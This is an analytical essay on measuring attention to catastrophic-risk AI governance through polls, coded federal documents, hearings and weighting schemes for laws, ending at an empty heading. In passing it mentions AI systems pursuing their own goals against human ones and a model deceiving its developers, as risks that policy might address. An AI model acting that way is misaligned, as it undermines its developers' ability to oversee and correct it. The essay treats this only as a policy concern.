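Estimates of how neglected AI governance is should not count the share of people who worry about AI, or who want more regulation, as a resource. These people have given the problem no money and perhaps very little thought. Their number also depends too much on which question a poll asks. Counting AP-NORC's 35 percent as supporters would give about 95 million American adults, while counting Puck's 1 percent would give 2.7 million, so the totals would differ by a factor of 35 whatever value the estimate assigned to each supporter.

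Asking people to pick their single most important issue comes closest to measuring salience, but too few pick AI to track changes over time. In a poll of 1,000 people, 1 percent is ten people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Navigator Research's question, which asks people to pick five issues, is a reasonable compromise because people still have to leave issues out, the share picking AI is large enough to measure, and the group has asked the same question several times.

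This figure works better as an index than as an amount of money. Someone who treats attention as a condition could use it to adjust solvability. If political attention rose in proportion to the share who picked AI, which is a large assumption, the increase in that share from 7 to 21 percent would make an extra worker about 39 percent more valuable, using the earlier exponent of 0.3. The same calculation using support for regulation, which rose from 60 to 66 percent, gives an increase of only about 3 percent.

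She would still need to know what share of the 21 percent had catastrophe in mind. If a third did, the relevant figure would be 7 percent, the same as the share who picked AI for any reason in December 2025.

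## Separating catastrophic risk from jobs, bias and competitiveness

Officials, like voters, use "AI" to refer to many different issues. A pollster can ask voters what worries them, but an estimator has to judge from the text of a hearing or bill how much of it concerns catastrophic risk. A count of all AI attention includes school chatbots, hiring software and competition with China, so multiplying it by the share that concerns catastrophic risk usually shrinks it a great deal. The size of the reduction depends on the estimator's rule for deciding what counts as catastrophic risk.

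### Rules for assigning a risk share

Suppose a committee holds a two-hour hearing on AI in banking, and one senator spends six minutes asking what would happen if criminals used AI to shut down the payments system. The table shows four ways to score the hearing.

| Rule | What the estimator counts | Risk share of the banking hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention | The whole hearing, if anyone raises catastrophic risk | 100% |
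| Good coverage | The whole hearing, if someone discusses the risk in detail | 100% or 0%, depending on the six minutes |
| Main subject | The whole hearing, if catastrophe is its main topic | 0% |
| Share of time | The part of the hearing spent on catastrophe | 5% |

Counting the share of time spent on catastrophic risk fits the formula best, because the conversion rate values a whole hearing and only a twentieth of this one was about catastrophe. This rule is also the slowest to apply, since someone has to watch the recording or mark up the transcript. The other rules need only a yes or no for each event, which a person or a language model can supply for hundreds of texts.

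A risk share can also describe a group of events. A share of 10 percent could mean that every hearing spent a tenth of its time on catastrophe, or that one hearing in ten was entirely about it. Both cases give the same total if all hearings have the same consequence weight. But if the one hearing in ten led to a law and the rest led nowhere, an average share would miss most of the attention that mattered, so it is safer to score each event separately.

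### Risks in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) has the most useful data for this purpose. It covers 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. It includes only documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

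Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains a list of 24 categories of AI risk, had already used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the archive. The model gave each document a score from 1 to 3 in every category:

- 1 means that the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 means minimal coverage, which is a mention of no more than a few sentences with no specific measures against the risk.
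- 3 means good coverage, with explicit measures and clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

A document counts under a risk category only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board does not count under "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those documents that give it good coverage. Multiplying the two gives the share of all documents with good coverage. The table shows this calculation for the three categories closest to catastrophic risk and three others.

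| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth | Good coverage, share of all 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% | 1.5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% | 5.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% | 7.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% | 6.0% |
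| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% | 5.4% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19% | 1.0% |

Loss of control and jobs both get very little attention, which is surprising in the case of jobs given how many voters see AI as a threat to workers. Competitive dynamics are mentioned more than six times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, but most of those mentions are brief, and competitive dynamics rank behind cyberattacks and weapons on good coverage.

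The competitive dynamics category covers the danger that a race between companies or states will lead them to release unsafe systems. A document that simply urges America to beat China should not count, so the category's 251 documents do not measure enthusiasm for competitiveness. Many more documents could express that enthusiasm, and the model may have wrongly included some of them here.

She also can't add the rows together, because one bill on testing powerful models could mention all three catastrophic categories and be counted three times. The sum of 38, 123 and 112 is 273, or 40 percent of the documents, but this is right only if no document mentions more than one category. If every document in the two smaller groups also mentions dangerous capabilities, the total is 123, or 18 percent. The true figure is probably nearer 18 percent, because MIT's definition of dangerous capabilities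 already includes weapons development and cyber-offence.

The categories don't match catastrophic risk exactly either. The one for cyberattacks and weapons includes cheaper malware and lethal autonomous weapons, and many documents about these don't concern catastrophic harm. The appendix also appears to have swapped this category's description with the one for fraud and scams. A reader who followed the description instead of the heading would count 160 documents rather than 112, which is 43 percent too many.

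### How far to trust the classification

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it provides little evidence of how well the chosen model identifies rare categories. If 5.6 percent of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, there is a 71 percent chance that none of six randomly picked documents would mention it.

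The project's own warnings suggest that the counts are too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a text uses the language of governance, and it describes the scores as a guide to broad patterns. Its *AI Governance Map* adds that the model doesn't classify "governance failure" well enough to conclude that it is among the most covered risks. Hung and colleagues nevertheless report it as one of the most widely mentioned risks, appearing in 267 documents. In 2026 the initiative was still working on a systematic validation and relying on spot-checks.

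AGORA's annotators also split very large laws into separate documents, one for each AI provision, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, written by the CSET team that runs the archive. The annual defence authorisation act, which the AI Index counts as a single law, can therefore appear in AGORA many times. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which came from defence authorisation acts. This may help explain why 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, and why weapons feature so prominently in the table.

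AGORA leaves out laws that don't address AI directly. A bill to screen orders for synthetic DNA would not qualify unless it mentioned AI, even though it might do more to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic than most of the documents AGORA includes. Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, so a minor proposal that died in committee counts as much as a major executive order.

*Regulating AI* (2026) applies the same list of risks to reports by committees that American states set up to study AI. Thirteen percent of these reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, close to the 16 percent of federal documents that did. The difference is much larger for false or misleading information, which 44 percent of the state reports mentioned, compared with 13 percent of the federal documents. The similar shares for catastrophic risks are mildly reassuring, but mentions are the loosest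 measure, and the study describes them as only a rough proxy for attention.

### How much the discount depends on the rule

Congress held about 26 hearings on AI in 2025, which come to about $10.4 million at an illustrative price of $400,000 each. The table applies the different rules to that sum and assumes, without testing, that the hearings had the same mix of subjects as the 684 documents.

| Rule | Documents that qualify | Risk share | Value of the 26 hearings |
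|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 123 to 273 | 18% to 40% | $1.9 million to $4.2 million |
| Good coverage | 48 to 98 | 7% to 14% | $0.7 million to $1.5 million |
| Main subject, if it applies to a fifth of those with good coverage | 10 to 20 | 1.5% to 2.9% | $0.15 million to $0.3 million |

The highest value is about 27 times the lowest, although the hearings and their price are the same throughout. The first two rows give ranges because the published totals don't show how much the categories overlap. Anyone with the scores for individual documents could resolve this in minutes by counting each document once.

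The main-subject figures are based on a guess, because Hung and colleagues didn't record each document's main subject. A document mainly about catastrophe would almost certainly have good coverage of it, so 98 is a sensible upper limit, but the true number could be anywhere below that. Trackers that give each bill a single label don't necessarily help. For example, the American Action Forum, a think tank, files a bill by Senator Ted Cruz on children and chatbots under "Mitigating Harms", a label that could also apply to a bill on biological weapons.

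For a quick estimate, the best rule is probably to count documents with good coverage of catastrophic risk, using any mention as the upper limit and main subject as the lower. This rule still gives too much weight to long documents with one good paragraph on the subject. AGORA's annotators divide most documents into segments, tag each segment by subject and mark those with no practical effect. An estimator could correct for the problem by adding a tag for catastrophic risk and calculating its share of the segments that do have an effect. Because a second annotator reviews the tags, the estimator would also learn how often people disagree about what counts as catastrophic risk.

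### The hearing of 3 March 2026

Reading a title is much quicker than coding a document, but titles can mislead. For example, a March 2026 Senate hearing covered health care, manufacturing and robotics. *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) gives its official title as "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" in this title is something AI improves, as when a robot takes over a dangerous job.

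Other publications lost that meaning. Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026), a listing of the hearing, shortened the title, which put "AI" and "safety" side by side. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) called the hearing "an AI safety hearing", although its own headline described nearly the opposite. A search for the phrase "AI safety" would find the hearing on Hill Heat but not in the committee's announcement.

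The committee said that witnesses would present success stories. Three of the four came from Siemens, the radiology software company Rad AI, and the robot maker Agility Robotics. Nimitz Tech (2026) reports that they described AI that helps radiologists with diagnosis, simulations called digital twins that help manufacturers plan production, and robots in warehouses. The fourth, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, explained in his *Written statement* how to "maximize and sustain" the value of the American AI industry. According to Legis1, he also called for federal support for regional AI clusters.

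Senator Ted Budd, who chaired the hearing, acknowledged that people worry about their jobs, their children and their communities. His opening remarks, printed in *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), don't mention loss of control or AI-made weapons. The closest the hearing seems to have come to discussing misuse was a warning from Agility's co-founder, Damion Shelton, that Chinese humanoid robots have security flaws and send data to remote servers.

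A careful coder would therefore give the hearing a risk share of zero or nearly zero. A coder who relied on Hill Heat's title might give it 100 percent and, with a consequence weight of 0.5, add $200,000 to the estimate. Another who counted any mention of risk and defined cyber risk loosely could reach the same figure because of Shelton's remark about robots.

Vague titles also make hearings hard to sort by topic. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, all under the heading "Oversight of AI". One was on the future of journalism and another on election deepfakes. The title of the last, "Insiders' Perspectives", doesn't indicate what the insiders discussed.

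### Economic, geopolitical and ethical frames

Political scientists also sort attention to AI by issue frame, which is the way a speaker defines what an issue is about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) measured three frames in Twitter posts and *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. The innovation frame is about economic growth, the competition frame is about the risk of losing a technological contest with China, and the ethics frame covers bias, transparency, human rights and safety.

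| Source | Items about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages add up to 226, so the average article contained more than two of the three frames. The articles may well have been more thoughtful than the posts, but they were also much longer, which gave them more room to mention every frame. The any-mention rule also favors long texts, so a 300-page strategy is much more likely to qualify than a two-page bill devoted to one subject.

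None of the frames isolates catastrophic risk. The ethics frame includes both safety and hiring discrimination, while a speech about Chinese AI weapons would fall under competition. Schiff notes that a separate AI safety frame has gained ground since his data ended, as governments founded safety institutes and held summits. The frames are more useful for judging how attention to other subjects affects the governance of catastrophic risk, because people who talk about ethics are more likely to want regulation than people who talk about growth.

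### When attention to jobs or bias helps

Work on jobs or bias can indirectly help reduce catastrophic risk. A regulator that learns to audit hiring software gains staff who can question AI companies and read their technical documents. If a law requires developers to disclose how they test for bias, legislators can later extend it to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Some federal attention already has this double use. In the data of Hung and colleagues, 332 documents mention security flaws in AI systems, 73 of them with good coverage, and 163 mention a lack of transparency, 72 of them with good coverage. Better security makes powerful models harder to steal, and dangerous models are easier to notice when there is more transparency. The state committees in *Regulating AI* mostly wanted transparency for other reasons, and many argued that it would reduce bias.

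*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI could increase existential risk from sources researchers had already identified, even if no one builds a superintelligence. If so, rules for present systems can reduce catastrophic risk even when policymakers did not have that risk in mind.

Sceptics of existential risk have made a similar argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* contends that a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that researchers can reduce even that risk by working on present problems such as mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and an economic system unprepared for AI. Work on military misuse clearly helps with some catastrophes, but rules on disinformation seem less likely to help a company notice that a model is deceiving its developers. The spillovers from work on present problems are therefore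 probably larger for misuse than for loss of control.

Many proposals would also build less than they seem to. One Senate bill in the American Action Forum's tracker would create a framework for companies to report AI's effects on their workforce. This could get the government used to collecting information from AI users, but participation would be voluntary, the bill provides no money, and the data would go to labour officials. An estimator might reasonably assign it a spillover of a few percent.

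### When attention to competitiveness hurts

Attention to competitiveness can make catastrophe more likely by speeding up development and weakening the rules. At the March hearing, Budd called winning the race with China "paramount" and praised efforts to export American AI technology. Legis1 reports that a December 2025 executive order prioritized innovation and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If some of those laws require safety testing, striking them down would help the industry but also remove protection against catastrophe.

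Hearings meant to lead to regulation can have a similar effect. Leach counted 21 witnesses in the "Oversight of AI" series, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, who gave about 15 hours of testimony. She argues that their accounts of AI supported particular kinds of governance and made the alternatives look infeasible or even anti-American. She interprets what people said and doesn't measure whether any senator changed position, so her study shows how a hearing could do harm but not how much harm these hearings did.

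Concern about China has also produced policies that reduce catastrophic risk. Export controls on advanced chips limit who can train the largest models, and a government that fears Chinese espionage has a reason to demand better protection against model theft. The estimator should therefore set the sign of each text's share according to the policy it discusses, rather than apply a negative share to every text that mentions China.

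A fraction of a hearing can't literally be less than zero, so she needs a separate quantity, which can be called the net risk share:

net risk share = direct share + (share on each other subject × its spillover rate), added over all the other subjects

The spillover rate is how much an hour spent on another AI subject does for governing catastrophic risk, compared with an hour spent on catastrophic risk itself. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours on AI: 10 on catastrophic risk, 30 on jobs and bias, 40 on competitiveness and 20 on subjects with no effect on it. If the spillover rate for jobs and bias is a tenth, those 30 hours add the equivalent of 3 hours on catastrophic risk. The table shows how the total changes as the harm from time spent on competitiveness grows.

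| Spillover rate for competitiveness | Direct hours | Jobs and bias | Competitiveness | Net risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +3 | 0 | 13% |
| −0.1 | 10 | +3 | −4 | 9% |
| −0.3 | 10 | +3 | −12 | 1% |
| −0.4 | 10 | +3 | −16 | −3% |

The net share reaches zero when the rate is about −0.33. Competitiveness takes up so much of the legislature's time in this example that a modest change in a guessed rate can change whether its total attention to AI counts as a net help or a net harm.

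The consequence weight can also be negative. If the estimator gives a hearing both a negative share and a negative weight, their product is positive and a harmful hearing counts as a helpful one, so only one of them should be negative. If she has already allowed for helpful spillovers under solvability, she should use the direct share alone to avoid counting them twice.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

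Critics of the focus on existential risk often argue that it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. If concern about one risk does distract people from others, attention to jobs or bias might also distract them from catastrophic risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content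 but not in style.

Participants in the February study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May study rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the June study rated all three.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

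The May study gave the critics some support. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction. They also rated those harms as slightly more likely, but the evidence for this was weaker. The larger June study found neither effect. Its estimate for impact was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In that study, all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

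*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when she announced the paper. Its author thinks that people who worry about one danger from AI usually become more willing to worry about others. The February results are consistent with this, but the June results are too weak to establish it.

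The experiments test something narrower than competition for political attention. Participants saw only five headlines and gave their answers in the same session. The ratings also measure concern, which doesn't run out the way committee time does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

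Anyone making that argument about institutions has to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and that the investment then increased concern about existential risk. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but doubts that their influence comes from talk of existential risk.

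There is some evidence that governments can attend to both catastrophic risk and other AI issues. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. But drafters can lengthen an order to cover more subjects, while a committee has limited time for hearings. A hearing on AI and jobs might take the place of one on AI-made weapons, or of one on a subject unrelated to AI, such as cryptocurrency.

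An estimate for a single year doesn't need a separate deduction for crowding out. If a hearing on jobs replaced one on weapons, the count of weapons hearings is already one lower, and subtracting again would count the loss twice. Crowding out matters more to a forecaster, who has to decide whether a rise in attention to jobs next year will leave less time for catastrophic risk. The headline experiments can't show whether it will.

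## Weighting bills, laws and statements by their consequences

A bill that dies in committee and a law that carries fines can have the same risk share, so an estimator uses the consequence weight to distinguish them. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, as long as the conversion rate is the price of an event with a weight of 1. The ratios between weights matter more, such as how many failed bills count as much as one law.

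### What the counts leave out

States pass most American AI laws. Stanford HAI counted 150 state laws in 2025, compared with 25 federal laws since 2016. For the same year, MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for its clients, counted 145 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and Brennen (2026) counted 159 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

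Counts of introduced bills vary widely. MultiState found 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, including ones on facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210, because it followed only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) gives 1,561 bills in 45 states by the end of March 2026, more than MultiState's total for all of 2025. Some of these may be 2025 bills, since 23 states allow bills to carry over.

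Most AI bills will not become law. About 12 percent of the state AI bills in MultiState's 2025 count became law. In some Congresses, as few as 3 or 4 percent of public bills do, according to the Batten School's *Scoring Effectiveness in Congress*. Under 2 percent of federal AI bills passed both chambers in 2024.

Counting only enacted laws excludes bills that failed but still includes narrow laws. Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of them regulated companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The only provision on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, was a narrow Connecticut rule protecting whistleblowers at the companies that develop them.

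### Mayhew's landmark laws

Political scientists needed to separate important laws from trivial ones long before AI bills existed. For *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew wanted to know whether Congress passes fewer important laws when one party holds the White House and the other controls a chamber of Congress. He looked for laws that were both innovative and consequential, or that people at the time expected to be consequential, and found them in two sweeps:

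1. Sweep 1 used judgements from the time, mainly newspaper reviews of each congressional session.
2. Sweep 2 used histories of each policy area, whose authors knew how the laws had turned out.

Mayhew's lists of important laws either include a law or leave it out. Clinton and Lapinski (2006) report in *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994* that his updated Sweep 1 included 216 of about 16,900 laws, or 1.3 percent. His later *List of important enactments, 2021-2022* continues the series.

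An estimator could build a similar list for AI. The timeline of major policy news in Stanford HAI's 2026 report includes seven of the 150 state laws from 2025. Giving those seven a weight of 1 and the other 143 a weight of 0 would be quick and probably better than counting all 150 equally.

The method has some faults. Journalists cover controversial laws more than quiet ones, so the list partly measures controversy. Experts also disagree about which laws count as important. For 1981, Mayhew named two, while Stephen Stathis, another chronicler of Congress, named six. Mayhew also left out appropriations acts, so a law that gave a federal AI testing body most of its budget would not qualify.

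### Clinton and Lapinski's significance scores

Clinton and Lapinski combined 20 such sources to give every law a score, with a margin of error. Their data cover all 37,766 public laws that Congress passed between 1877 and 1994. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates students' ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the laws are the students, and each source is a question that a law "passes" if the source mentions it:

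chance that a source mentions a law = F(d × s − t)

In this formula, s is the law's unknown significance, d is how sharply the source distinguishes important laws from minor ones, and t is how hard it is for a law to get a mention in that source. F converts any number into a probability. Suppose d is 4 for two sources, but t is 6 for the strict one and 1 for the lenient one. A law with a significance of 1 has a 12 percent chance of a mention in the strict source and a 95 percent chance in the lenient one, so a mention in the strict source is much better evidence that a law is important. The model estimates s, d and t together from the pattern of mentions.

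For the about 34,000 laws that no source mentioned, Clinton and Lapinski based the scores on features that tend to accompany important laws, such as how many pages of the *Congressional Record* dealt with the bill and whether the two chambers needed a conference committee to settle their differences.

The results for civil rights laws look sensible. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 scores 1.86, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 1.52 and the Civil Rights Act of 1960 1.04. A law that extended the Civil Rights Commission for three years scores −0.15, and a one-year extension attached to a relief measure for a war widow scores −1.49. The standard errors are 0.43 for the 1964 act and 0.33 for the 1965 act, so the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance.

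These scores can't serve directly as consequence weights. A negative score means that a law was minor, while a negative consequence weight means that a measure does harm. The scale also has no true zero, so the scores don't show that the 1964 act is 1.8 times as important as the 1960 act. Clinton and Lapinski measure each Congress's output by counting only its laws that rank among the top 500 or the top 3,500, and estimates of neglectedness could use similar tiers.

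Applying the method to AI would take many sources that all judge the same thing. Legislative trackers are poorly suited to this because they select laws by subject. For example, *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) includes California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, but not the state's AB 621, which concerns sexual deepfakes. Stanford HAI's timeline includes both. The tracker covers only laws on how private companies govern AI, so its omission of AB 621 is not evidence of how important that law is.

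### Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness scores

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman take account of how far each bill gets. They designed their Legislative Effectiveness Score to measure how good individual members of Congress are at turning their proposals into law. Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* explains how it works:

1. Take every bill that a member sponsored in one Congress.
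2. Give each a weight of 1 if it is commemorative, such as a bill to rename a building, 5 if it is substantive, and 10 if it is substantive and significant.
3. Add up the weights of the member's bills that reached each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passing the chamber and becoming law.
4. Divide each sum by the same sum for the whole chamber.
5. Add the five fractions and multiply by N/5, where N is the number of members.

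As a formula:

score = (N ÷ 5) × (introduced share + committee share + beyond-committee share + passed share + law share)

where each share = (1 × C + 5 × S + 10 × SS) for the member ÷ (1 × C + 5 × S + 10 × SS) for the chamber

C, S and SS are the numbers of commemorative, substantive and significant bills that reached a given stage. A bill now counts as significant if it receives enough attention, such as two or more mentions in the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* during that Congress.

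The same sums can score a single bill. Suppose that members of the House introduce 10,000 bills, of which 1,200 get action in committee, 1,000 get action beyond committee, 800 pass the House and 300 become law. If nearly all are substantive, the total weights at the five stages are about 50,000, 6,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 1,500. A significant bill that becomes law then earns

(435 ÷ 5) × (10/50,000 + 10/6,000 + 10/5,000 + 10/4,000 + 10/1,500) = 1.13

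The table applies these invented totals to four real bills, based on the stage each had reached by 3 August 2026 according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It assumes that no bill skipped a stage, and it uses the House's totals for all four, although the real method scores each chamber separately.

| Bill | What it would do | Furthest stage | Score if substantive | Score if significant |
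|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Punish people who publish sexual images without consent, including AI fakes | Law | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| KIDS Act | Protect children online, partly by making chatbots disclose that they are AI | Passed the House | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safety and other laws | Introduced | 0.009 | 0.017 |

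On these assumptions, a law counts as much as about 65 introduced bills of the same kind. This is a far better starting point than counting them equally. But the DEFIANCE Act gets half the points of a law without having changed any policy, which makes sense for judging a senator's skill but is too generous for judging consequences.

An estimator should also drop the N/5 scaling. It makes the average member's score 1 in every Congress, so the scores always add up to 435, even if the House passes twice as many laws as before. The committee stage already includes hearings on a bill, so she shouldn't weight them separately.

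The scheme partly solves the problem of very large bills absorbing smaller ones. Since 2021, software has compared the text of bills in five-word sequences, and a sponsor gets credit if a substantial part of her bill ends up in someone else's law. An AI provision that becomes part of the annual defence act could therefore get the weight of a law instead of a weight near zero.

### State laws that shrank or stalled

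The effectiveness score gives the same credit to every substantive law that isn't significant, so it can't measure how strong a law is. Judging a law's strength requires reading it and following what happens to it.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and AB 621 two weeks later. SB 53 makes large developers disclose safety protocols and incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. AB 621 extends an existing state law on sexual deepfakes. Each adds one to the total of 150. SB 53 matters far more for catastrophic risk, but that difference belongs in the risk share. The consequence weight should depend on how much a law makes people do, so a narrow deepfake law can get a high weight. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, carries criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours, while much of SB 53 concerns disclosure. An estimator who gave SB 53 a high consequence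 weight because it concerns catastrophe would count its subject twice.

Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025. Supporters had promoted the original bill as the most comprehensive AI law in the country, but according to Stanford HAI, legislators removed most of the obligations on private companies and kept bans on uses such as manipulating people's behaviour and producing child sexual abuse material. A weight based on news coverage of the original bill would be much too high for the law that passed.

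Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in May 2024, covered discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. In 2025 legislators postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026, and in 2026, Brennen reports, they significantly reduced its scope. AI Law Tracker, a compliance service, gives the act's date as 1 January 2027. The measures that delayed and narrowed the act could each count as another Colorado AI law. CAID (2026), which tracks state AI bills, counts 13 core AI laws in Colorado from more than 108 bills since 2021.

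### Frontier-model bills in 2026

Bills about the most advanced models are rare, and their prospects in 2026 depended heavily on where legislators introduced them. In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Brennen counted 159 state AI laws that year, including these two.

A handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026, and Illinois went furthest. The state passed legislation requiring independent audits of certain large frontier developers, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies. The audits will begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. California's governor had also signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate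 of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

A state's population is a poor guide to how much weight its AI audit law should get. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts, and argued that a few large states can set a standard that the rest of the market follows. If so, the Illinois audits could affect every user of the audited models, and a second state that copies the law would add much less than the first. Giving each state's law the same weight would then overstate the effect of the copies.

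The Data Center Moratorium Act, sponsored by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, comes close to a ban on superintelligence. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require government review of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect consumers and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies.

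The moratorium bill is very unlikely to pass. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The moratorium bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing and 100 times the effect of SB 53, it would have a tenth of SB 53's weight.

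### Preemption and negative weights

In American law, preemption means federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up the task force to challenge state AI laws and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Intelligibberish reported in April that a House bill for a temporary moratorium had gained little support.

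Counting such a bill as attention to AI governance would give it the wrong sign. Its weight should depend on what it would remove and what it would put in its place:

weight of a preemption bill = chance of passage × (effect of the new federal rules − effect of the state rules it cancels)

Suppose the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois have a combined effect of 3, and a bill that would cancel them has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the bill includes no federal rules to replace them, its weight is −0.3. If it included federal rules with an effect of 1, its weight would be −0.2, and with an effect of 4 it would be +0.1. The "consistent national approach" that CCIA argues for could therefore have a positive or negative weight, depending on how strict the national rules were.

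Federal pressure can also discourage states from passing laws, even if it cancels none. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, although the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. Brennen thinks preemption efforts may explain part of the drop and may have steered states towards subjects that the order exempted, such as child safety. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop. Blaming the order for the whole decline would make the order's weight too negative.

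Some laws need both a positive and a negative weight. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the state's power to restrict the use of computing, which would make it harder to regulate dangerous models. It also requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to have a risk management policy that lets people override the system. The estimator can weight these two provisions separately.

Repeals are easy to miss because no government publication lists them, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* points out. Its dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 had to be compiled from historical newspapers and reference books. For AI, someone estimating neglectedness can check whether each new law amends an earlier one.

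### Executive orders, voluntary commitments and speeches

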